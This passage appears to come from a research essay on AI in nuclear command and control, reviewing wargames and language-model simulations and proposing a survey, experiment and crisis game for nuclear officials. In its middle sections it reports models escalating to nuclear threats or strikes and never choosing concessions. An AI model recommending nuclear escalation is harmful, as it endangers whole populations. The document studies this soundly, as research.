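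More than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society took part in a scenario exercise in Washington in April 2025. They examined how new AI in NC3 might affect deterrence over the next five years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025). One scenario, published in the institute's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), describes a world in which states put more AI into NC3 but a complex set of international norms governs its use. An exercise like this can reveal disagreements about what such norms should cover. To measure how AI affects people's decisions, researchers would need to give it to some teams and withhold it from others, as Rautenbach recommends.

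Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) came closer to that design in *Human vs. Machine*, a game about an AI weapon, though it had no nuclear options. They formed 48 teams from 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, the team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China was either seeking to escalate or content with the status quo.

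China's behaviour changed what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no measurable effect. On Lushenko's questionnaire, though, American officers trusted an AI technology more when it was more precise. Trust in a weapon may not predict how people use it when they also have to worry about a war with China. The game may also have been too small to detect an effect of accuracy. If the teams split evenly, 24 would have had the accurate weapon and 24 the inaccurate one, and the share choosing a given action might have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points between the two groups to be distinguishable from chance.

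### The same game with language models

Lamparth and colleagues then had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, play the game. In each game, one model received descriptions of six players, wrote an imaginary discussion among them and chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models were no more like the experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the humans to let the AI weapon select targets, but all three models were more likely to recommend holding fire unless the Chinese fired first. Payne, whose own study is described below, summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the humans, but these results are more mixed than that.

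The imaginary discussions between players were the weakest part. Lamparth and colleagues describe them as having a "farcical harmony", with little real interaction. Even describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Crisis games are useful largely because people with different temperaments argue, and the models did not reproduce that.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

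In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total and no human players.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. When a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" would make the action one to three steps more extreme. Its opponent was not told that this was an accident.

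The paper gives 95% for two different results. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, for example by announcing that they were considering it. In another, it is the share in which at least one side reached the level of "tactical nuclear use", meaning a limited strike on a military target.

The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be lower than even the second figure, 95%. Payne counted every option at or above that level on his scale, and two of the higher ones are only threats to attack cities or preparations to do so. He reports that three times a model made a threat of this kind when neither side had used a nuclear weapon.

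All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

The rules and prompts gave the models strong reasons to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, he warned them that they would lose their allies if they backed down. A human player might also have escalated under those instructions.

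Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. He also considers 21 games too few to be statistically confident in all his findings.

### The same model, a different result

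In August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models with a much larger set of simpler questions. The group turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to some scenarios. They asked each model every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

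Half the scenarios were about escalation. In these, the model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its responses. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, and nuclear threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model.

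GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of Payne's games but almost never recommended using nuclear weapons in the benchmark. Part of this gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. Suppose each player had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at every decision. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so two players would make 32 decisions, and the chance of at least one nuclear strike would be:

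1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

A model that looks very restrained in single answers could therefore still be involved in a nuclear strike in about half of such games. The rules, the prompts and the presence of an opponent probably explain much of the remaining difference.

Models also gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate. They had no human answers to compare with the models'.

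### What a model's choices can be used for

None of this is evidence of what leaders think. A president may hold back out of fear, guilt or concern for the country's survival, while a model's output depends on its training and instructions. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 showed restraint because its training rewarded answers that people judged harmless, although he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, that restraint resulted from a company's choices about its product.

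The results matter if officials use such models for advice. An adviser who consults a model that often suggests nuclear threats may come to see such threats as a normal option. Researchers could show officials a model's real recommendation and record whether they follow it, question it or ask to run the model again. They could also tell some officials that the model had given a different answer to the same question a minute earlier.

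Researchers can also use models to test a scenario before presenting it to people who are hard to recruit. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 responses about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which was not one of the original options. A researcher who learned this before meeting a group of retired generals could add the option. But a trial with models can't show that the scenario is realistic or that officials would understand it the way models do.

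Leo Keay's RUSI commentary, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, also treats models as a tool for exploration, not prediction. Keay thinks the King's College study offers limited insight into real escalation because its scenarios are too abstract. He runs hundreds of simulations of more specific conflicts, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and finds that nuclear weapons tend to appear when a country is about to lose the war, not when it is close to collapse. Keay reports that human tabletop exercises led him to the same conclusion. But his instructions to the model include lessons from wargames, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

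### Could models stand in for officials?

Some researchers want to go further and use models as simulated survey respondents. They would describe a person to the model, such as a retired admiral with ten years in nuclear command, and treat its answers as estimates of what such a person would say. In a related proposal, the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a nuclear crisis might escalate.

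Using language models in place of people is attractive because real nuclear decision makers are hard to reach. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which models imitated the survey answers of different demographic groups with some success. In their own game, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also agreed with the human experts about which of three scenario features mattered. However, two of those features had no measurable effect on the experts or the models, so the models had to match only one real effect.

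Simulated officials would be least reliable on what researchers most need to know, which is how individual leaders differ and what they privately believe. Leaders differ partly in temperament, and even extreme differences in temperament did not affect how Lamparth's models played. Newer models may do better, but they still learn mainly from text, and leaders seldom write down what they privately believe about nuclear weapons. Harry Truman, for example, said publicly that the Soviets had the bomb but privately doubted it, so a model based on his public statements would have been wrong about what he believed.

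A simulated North Korean general would be harder still to check. His answers might reflect what outsiders have written about North Korea, and the 31% figure could be an example. The only way to find out would be to ask real North Korean generals, and anyone who could do that would not need the simulation. Running the model thousands of times would make the estimate look precise without making it more accurate.

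The American armed forces made early attempts to replace human wargame players with computer models. According to research by Emery that Lamparth and colleagues cite, this made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons.

### Do games predict what leaders would do?

Games played by people avoid some of these problems, but nobody can check them against a real nuclear war either. The players know that no one will die, which could make them reckless or could make restraint easier, since they can hold back without risking a real city. Schneider and colleagues cite the strategist Thomas Schelling's recollection that players came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". This suggests that they took the game seriously, but not that they decided as they would have in a real crisis.

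Few of the players resemble the people who would decide in a real crisis. In Schneider's game, 27% had government experience and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts, while 18% were students or early in their careers. About 71% were American. The game also ran in Thailand, Norway and Argentina, none of which has nuclear weapons.

The teams did not face a live opponent either. Other State never responded to their plans, and the second scenario was the same whatever they had done in the first. This made the teams easy to compare, but a team that hacked its enemy's nuclear command never had to deal with the enemy's reaction.

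For these reasons, the differences between groups are more informative than the share of teams that used nuclear weapons (9%), which is not an estimate of how often leaders would use them. The same is true of survey experiments. If a hacking tool made players more aggressive and a weakness made some of them automate, leaders might well react in the same direction.

Group discussion is the main advantage of a game, but it can also mislead. One player in Schneider's game reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". An American president's advisers could argue just as hard, but they would have no legal power to stop an order to use nuclear weapons.

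## How a better study could be built

Researchers have used surveys, interviews, experiments and games, each with different people, so nobody can tell whether an official who distrusts AI on a questionnaire would also distrust it in a crisis. A better study would use all four methods with the same people and repeat the core questions every year. It could start in the United States and Britain, where researchers have already reached officials and legislators, and add other countries as local partners agreed to join.

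### Who would be on the list

The Institute for Security and Technology recruited through its own networks, which favours people the organisers already know. *The effect of sampling mode on response rate and bias* (López, 2022) describes a method that starts from institutions. Researchers identify the most powerful organisations and the commanding posts in each, then look up who holds those posts. A list of posts suits this subject because it stays valid when a minister resigns or a general retires.

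| Role | Posts on the list | Whom to invite |
|---|---|---|
| Can order nuclear use | Head of government, or members of the committee that decides | Everyone, including former holders |
| Advises | National security adviser, defence minister, chief of the armed forces, and their deputies | Everyone |
| Commands forces or runs warning | Heads of the nuclear forces; warning officers; launch crews | Every commander; a random sample of the others |
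| Sets policy and budgets | Nuclear policy staff in the ministries; legislators on defence committees and their aides | A random sample, or everyone where there are few |

Few serving heads of government would take part. *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, 2021) suggests that advisers, cabinet members and senior officers can often stand in for them. But advisers may disagree with the leader, so researchers should ask them separately what they believe and what they think the leader believes. Smetana and colleagues did this for nuclear strikes.

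Many specialists advise against choosing powerful people at random because they expect the most important ones to refuse, leaving a small sample of minor figures. López checked this against 282 samples of politicians, officials, business leaders and other elites. The average response rate was 80% in the random samples and 50% in the others. The studies differed in other ways too, so random selection may not have caused the higher rate, but López found no sign that it does harm. He also simulated repeated samples from data on 2,658 members of party elites, and both random and non-random selection gave accurate results for age, sex and ideology. These findings may not apply to missile officers, who, unlike party politicians, are not used to strangers asking for their opinions.

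### Persuading them to take part

Dietrich and colleagues recommend working with an institution that officials already trust. One team reached American foreign policy elites through the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Texas National Security Network. The partner will usually want a say in the questions, so researchers should settle the wording before the partner sends invitations. Researchers should also raise money from funders with different views of AI, because the Future of Life Institute paid for several of the existing American projects.

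The first meeting should be in person. In López's data, face-to-face surveys averaged a response rate of 67%, compared with 50% for those by post or online. Surveys that mixed face-to-face and telephone interviews had the lowest average, 39%, so the method of contact can't fully explain the differences. *Surveying individual political elites* (2018) adds that politicians dislike being treated as "just another number" and are reluctant to join research that only adds up their answers. A conversation after the questionnaire gives them a chance to explain their answers.

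Heidi Hardt did something similar at NATO. Over six months she met 120 ambassadors, officials and military representatives one at a time. Each completed a five-minute experiment on paper and answered interview questions for the rest of the meeting. Nuclear officials would probably tolerate about 15 minutes of questions, much less than the 30 to 50 minutes that the Institute for Security and Technology designed its survey to take.

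Money will not persuade many officials to take part, because anti-corruption rules often prevent them from accepting it. Dietrich and colleagues found that officials were more interested in the results, and some were annoyed with earlier researchers who had never sent any. The organisers could promise each participant a private briefing on the results within a few months. The same three researchers report on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that officials were also more likely to take part if they felt safe.

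Suppose one country has 60 senior nuclear posts and 40 of the people in them answer. If those 40 were like a random sample, the margin of error for an answer near 50% would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) × √((60 − 40) ÷ (60 − 1)) ≈ 0.09

The second square root corrects for the small population. It cuts the margin of error from about 15 points to 9 because the researchers have heard from two thirds of that population.

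Refusals could distort the result far more. If 24 of the 40 participants are worried about AI in missile warning, the survey will report 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the 20 people who refused is worried, to 73%, if all of them are. The researchers should therefore telephone everyone who refuses and ask them just one question. They can also compare participants who agreed at once with those who needed several reminders, since reluctant participants may resemble the people who never agreed.

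### Six questions to ask everywhere

The questionnaire should begin by describing rule-based software, machine learning and language models in a sentence or two each. It should name tasks instead of using the term "NC3", which has a narrower meaning in China than in the United States. Every question should concern an imagined system, so that people can answer without knowing or revealing anything about a real one. These are the core questions, as an American would see them:

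1. Which kinds of software, if any, would you accept in your own country's forces for each of these tasks: detecting a launch, combining data from several sensors, judging a rival's intentions, recommending a response, and checking that an order is genuine?
2. Suppose your country used machine learning to detect missile launches. What is the chance that, within ten years, it would report an attack that was not happening and officers would pass the report to the president? Give your best estimate, then the lowest and highest figures you would find plausible.
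3. What would your answers be if Russia used the same software and the report went to its president?
4. Imagine 100 such false reports reaching your own president during 100 separate crises. In how many would the worst result be a brief scare, a higher state of alert, a conventional attack, or the use of nuclear weapons?
5. Engineers can adjust the software so that it misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. Should they do this, leave it alone, or adjust it the other way?
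6. A rival announces that it has put machine learning into its warning system. What should your country do first: adopt similar software, propose talks, make its forces harder to destroy, do something else, or do nothing?

Multiplying the answers to the second and fourth questions gives a rough estimate of the risk of nuclear use. One official might see a 20% chance of a false report and expect 5 in 100 such reports to end in nuclear use. Another might see a 2% chance of a false report but expect 50 in 100 to end in nuclear use. Both estimates come to 1%, but the first official has more reason to want better software, and the second has more reason to care about what happens after a false report.

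The difference between the second and third answers measures how much more people trust their own side with the same technology. The fifth question separates those who fear false alarms from those who fear a missed attack. Lora Saalman thought Chinese experts worried more about a missed attack. Each question should include a "don't know" option, because the number of officials without an opinion is a useful result.

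Asking people for a plausible range would show how sure they are of their estimates, which Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment on MPs could not show. The Institute for Security and Technology collected ranges, but for forecasts of when very advanced AI would arrive.

Participants could also guess how officials in another country would answer. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven pairs of surveys to compare what 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite thought the public believed with what the public said. The elites thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. The same technique, applied to the sixth question, might show, for example, that Americans expect 80% of Chinese officials to favour copying a rival's software when only 40% do. That would directly measure the kind of misperception that Robert Jervis thought could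 lead to war.

Researchers should test the survey on recently retired officials before running the main one. They should also have the computer shuffle the answer options, which the Institute for Security and Technology did not do.

### One experiment, and what it could detect

After answering the questions, each participant would read two short briefings set in different crises. Both would report that a missile attack is probably under way. In one, the assessment would come from a team of analysts, and in the other, from a machine-learning system with the same record in tests. A computer would randomly choose which crisis involved the machine-learning system and which briefing came first.

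Participants would estimate the chance that the attack was real, then say what they would do in their own job. A warning officer would decide whether to report it, and an adviser whether to tell the leader to wait. Legislators, who have no part in handling a warning, would give only the estimate. Casting everyone as a national security adviser would be simpler, but people may behave oddly in an unfamiliar role. Dietrich and colleagues cite a study in which hawkish citizens became more hawkish, and dovish ones more dovish, when they imagined themselves as decision makers.

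The researchers would change only the source of the assessment, because a small sample cannot support more. Suppose they recruited 117 people, as many as Schwartz and Horowitz had MPs, and showed each person just one briefing. They would want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a yes-or-no answer near 50%, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would be:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 58.5) ≈ 0.26

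The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84, for 80% power. The average group size is 58.5. Software would have to change the answers by 26 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

When everyone reads both briefings, each person serves as their own comparison. The precision then depends on how many people answer the two differently. If 20% do, the smallest detectable difference is:

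2.8 × √(0.2 ÷ 117) ≈ 0.12

This would happen if 16% of participants acted on the analysts' warning but not on the software's, and 4% did the reverse. If Schwartz and Horowitz had split their MPs into two groups instead of showing everyone both threats, they would have had only about a one in six chance of detecting the nine-point effect they found.

Percentage estimates give more information than yes-or-no answers. If the gap between a person's two estimates typically varies by about 20 points from one participant to another, 117 people would be enough to detect an average shift of about 5 points. The researchers should register their predictions and main outcome in advance, as both British studies did.

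### When people will not say what they think

An officer may believe the software is more reliable than the commander but be unwilling to admit it. A list experiment lets people express such a view without stating it. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, about 30% of people presumably agree with the sensitive statement.

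Haley Swedlund used this method to ask foreign aid officials in 20 African countries about a belief few would have wanted to admit openly. She estimated that over 45% believed their agency would keep paying a government that had turned to severe repression, as long as it complied in other ways.

This privacy comes at a high price in precision. With 117 people, and counts that have a variance of 1, the margin of error is:

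1.96 × √(1 ÷ 58.5 + 1 ÷ 58.5) ≈ 0.36

If the estimate were 30%, the true share could then be anywhere from zero to two thirds of the group. Reducing the margin of error to 10 percentage points would take about 1,540 people, far more than a survey of senior nuclear officials could realistically recruit.

Rolling a die is less wasteful. Each person rolls it in private, says "yes" after a one or a two whatever they believe, and otherwise answers honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the roll or the person's own view, but the researchers know that about a third of people had to say it. If 20% of the group really hold the view, about 47% will say "yes", and the researchers can calculate the 20% from that figure. The method fails if people don't trust it or refuse to say "yes" to something they reject.

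The table compares these methods for 117 people and for 40. It leaves out the correction for a small population.

| Method | 117 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error, direct question | 9 points | 15 points |
| Margin of error, die (true share 20%) | 14 points | 23 points |
| Margin of error, list experiment | 36 points | 62 points |
| Smallest detectable difference, one briefing each | 26 points | 44 points |
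| Smallest detectable difference, both briefings (20% change their answer) | 12 points | 20 points |

Direct questions in a confidential setting are probably best for senior officials, with the die used for one or two sensitive items. The list experiment is better suited to staff colleges, where researchers could combine answers from several years of students.

### Do stated views predict conduct?

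The most serious objection is that opinions given calmly may not predict what someone will do in a crisis, with only minutes to decide. Fear and tiredness affect judgement, colleagues apply pressure, and people are often wrong about how they would behave. Existing research gives this objection some support. Precision mattered to officers who answered a questionnaire about military AI but had no measurable effect in a game, though the two studies involved different people and weapons. To test the objection properly, researchers need to give the same people a questionnaire and then observe them in a simulated crisis.

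The interview would come straight after the questionnaire. The interviewer would ask participants to talk through the answers they found hardest and say what evidence would change those answers. Two people who had not seen the questionnaire answers would then code the transcripts separately, so that the interviews provided an independent measure of each participant's views.

Some months later, the same people would play a crisis game in teams of five. At one point a warning system reports an attack, and the team has ten minutes left to respond. The team can check the report against other sensors, but this takes three of the ten minutes. Each player privately writes down what they think the team should do, once before any discussion and again after it. Then the team decides.

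The private answers are essential because there would be so few teams. Sixty players would form 12 teams, and comparing six warned by software with six warned by analysts could reveal only a difference of about 80 points or more. Each team should therefore face both kinds of warning, in separate rounds, and the main analysis should use the private answers of the 60 individuals.

Suppose 30 of them had said in the survey that they would wait for confirmation of a software warning and 30 had said they would not. If 80% of the first group chose to check the report in the game, compared with 40% of the second, the survey would have predicted their behaviour fairly well. If 60% of each group did, their survey answers would not have predicted their behaviour. With groups this small, the researchers could reliably detect only a gap of about 36 percentage points or more, so they could miss a weaker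 link.

The second private answer would help to explain any failure. If players kept to their survey answers when alone but dropped them after the discussion, they gave way to the group. If they had already changed their minds before anyone spoke, they were probably reacting to time pressure or the details of the scenario. Afterwards, the interviewer could show players their earlier answers and ask what had changed.

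What players look at is also evidence of how they behave, and it is harder to fake than a claim of caution on a form. Dietrich and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Alex Mintz and his co-authors gave 44 senior US Air Force officers a series of choices on a computer and worked out which decision strategies the officers used at each stage. In the crisis game, a computer could similarly record whether players opened the sensor data before accepting the software's conclusion.

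People may act differently in a game than in a real crisis, so the researchers should also look at real behaviour. Legislators vote on nuclear budgets, and anyone can compare those votes with legislators' answers as a group. Armed forces test their warning crews in drills, so a defence ministry could match its officers' questionnaires with their performance in them and publish only how closely the two were related.

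Even if the survey failed all these tests, it could still help to predict other decisions. Officials take months to choose software, write rules for its use and decide how much testing to demand. They do this in offices, with time to think, in conditions much closer to those in which people answer questionnaires. Their decisions also determine what a leader sees when an alarm sounds.

### Countries where researchers can't ask

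No single method of recruitment would work in all nine nuclear-armed states. The table suggests where to start in each.

| State | People to approach | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Former officials; congressional staff; serving officials, with permission | War-college students; hearings |
| United Kingdom | MPs, through polling companies; former ministers and officials | Staff-college students; parliamentary evidence |
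| France | Retired officers and officials, through a French institute | Published debates about doctrine |
| India and Pakistan | Retired officers and officials, through local institutes | Staff-college students, if the armed forces agree |
| Israel | Former officials, with questions about other states' forces only | Writing on military AI in general |
| China and Russia | Specialists and retired officers, through a local partner with official approval | Military journals; unofficial talks |
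| North Korea | Nobody, realistically | Laws and official statements |

Researchers can sometimes conduct surveys in closed states, and López's collection includes one of Communist Party members in Beijing. But nuclear weapons are a far more dangerous subject, and an official in an authoritarian state who gives a foreigner an unwelcome answer could lose a job or go to prison. If local partners cannot protect participants, researchers should not survey them. Researchers should also be wary of answers from a survey that the government has approved, because participants may assume that officials will read their answers.

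Former officials can replace serving ones for questions about how decisions are made, such as whether officers would pass on an alarm. They are less useful for questions about current software, which they may never have seen. There are many staff-college students, and some will command forces one day, but they lack experience at the top. But experience may not make people more rational. Dietrich and colleagues cite a study by Lior Sheffer and others which found that legislators in three democracies were in some ways more prone than ordinary citizens to well-known errors of judgement.

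For some states, texts are the only substitute. Researchers would collect speeches and articles by people in the listed posts, or by officers who write for military journals. Native speakers would code each passage for the kind of AI, the task, whose system it is, and how likely and how serious the writer thinks a failure would be. Two of them should code every passage separately to show how often they agree. Software could then code thousands of texts, but it cannot recover opinions that censors removed or that writers never dared to express.

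Researchers could test these substitutes in the United States and Britain by comparing the views of serving officials with those of former officials and students, and with published texts. If American texts did not match what American officials said in confidence, there would be little reason to trust Chinese texts more. If former officials were 10 points more worried than serving ones, readers would know that gaps of that size occur, though the gap in Russia might be different.

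### Protecting the participants and the results

Dietrich and colleagues advise researchers to get approval from an ethics board before they contact anyone. They also suggest that participants in a spoken study can consent aloud, after hearing a short script about the study's purpose, how the data will be used and their right to refuse. Spoken consent has an added advantage for nuclear officials because no signed form links their names to the study. Researchers should also consider whose time they are using, since an hour's interview takes a warning officer away from the job.

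In a group of 60, people can be identified even after their names are removed. Suppose a report gives the result for all 40 participants (24 worried) and for the 39 civilians among them (23 worried). Anyone can subtract one from the other and learn that the only military officer was worried. The organisers should therefore not publish any figure for a group of fewer than ten people, or any pair of figures from which such a figure could be worked out by subtraction. A nuclear study would face the same limits as Swedlund, who had to promise not to identify her participants' institutions and whose samples from each agency were too small to compare.

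Participants should choose their own code words, so that researchers can link answers from year to year without keeping a list of names. The answers should stay on computers without internet access, and nobody should enter transcripts into a commercial language model. British and European Union law gives political opinions extra protection as personal data. Other countries may forbid researchers to send individual answers abroad, in which case each national team should keep its own data and share only totals.

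Secrecy laws can bind officials long after they leave their posts. Asking about imagined systems reduces the risk that participants will reveal secrets, but someone explaining an answer may still mention a real system. The interviewer should warn participants beforehand, stop them if it happens, and delete the passage using a procedure that the host institution's lawyers have already approved. Governments could also run a classified version with their own cleared researchers. This would reach people outsiders cannot, but nobody outside government could check the results, and participants might be more guarded with their employer than with a university.

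A rival could exploit the findings as well. Suppose the study showed that British officers usually dismiss a warning from software alone but almost always believe one that radar confirms. An enemy who wanted to cause a false alarm would know to fake both. Evidence that legislators back down when a computer controls an opponent's weapons might tempt a government to automate its own. The list of participants would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

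The study's main benefit would be to correct what governments wrongly believe about each other, which requires publishing at least some of the results. A reasonable compromise is to publish how worried officials are and which uses of AI they would accept, but withhold details of what persuades officers that an attack is real. Former officials from more than one country could check the report for such details before publication. The researchers should specify in advance what these reviewers may remove, so that no government can use security as an excuse to suppress an embarrassing result.

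Participants will also know that rivals may read the report, so some might exaggerate their confidence in their own side's systems, much as governments do. The researchers could test for this in a trial with former officials. They would truthfully tell half of them that their answers will be published, and the other half that only the research team will see them. If the first group sounded much more confident, readers should give less weight to the confidence expressed in the main survey.

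### Asking again each year

An annual survey could show whether opinions change as AI changes, but small samples make change hard to detect. If researchers questioned a different 117 people each year, the margin of error for the change in an answer near 50% would be about 13 points. If they questioned the same people each year and 20% changed their answers, the margin would be about 8 points.

Some people would leave their posts between surveys. The researchers should invite each person's successor to take part and, for at least two more years, keep surveying those who left. They could then tell whether a rise in concern came from people changing their minds or from new people arriving. They would also learn how quickly the views of former officials diverge from those of serving officials, which would help to judge studies that can reach only former officials.

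The wording of the core questions must stay the same as the technology changes. This is easier if the questions describe what the software does instead of naming products. One or two extra questions each year could cover whatever is new.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, should answer in spring and the other half in autumn. If a major incident became public in between, the two groups' answers could be compared to estimate its effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey could not measure such an effect because it closed just before a major incident became public. With 117 participants, one year of the survey would reliably detect only a swing of about 26 points or more, but news that changed officials' minds about nuclear warning might well cause a swing that large.

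The full programme would be expensive and officials would tire of it, so the six questions and the experiment could run every year, and the interviews and the game every third year. If money ran short, the game should be the last part cut from the first round, because it is unclear how far the annual figures can be trusted until someone has compared the same people's answers with their behaviour.
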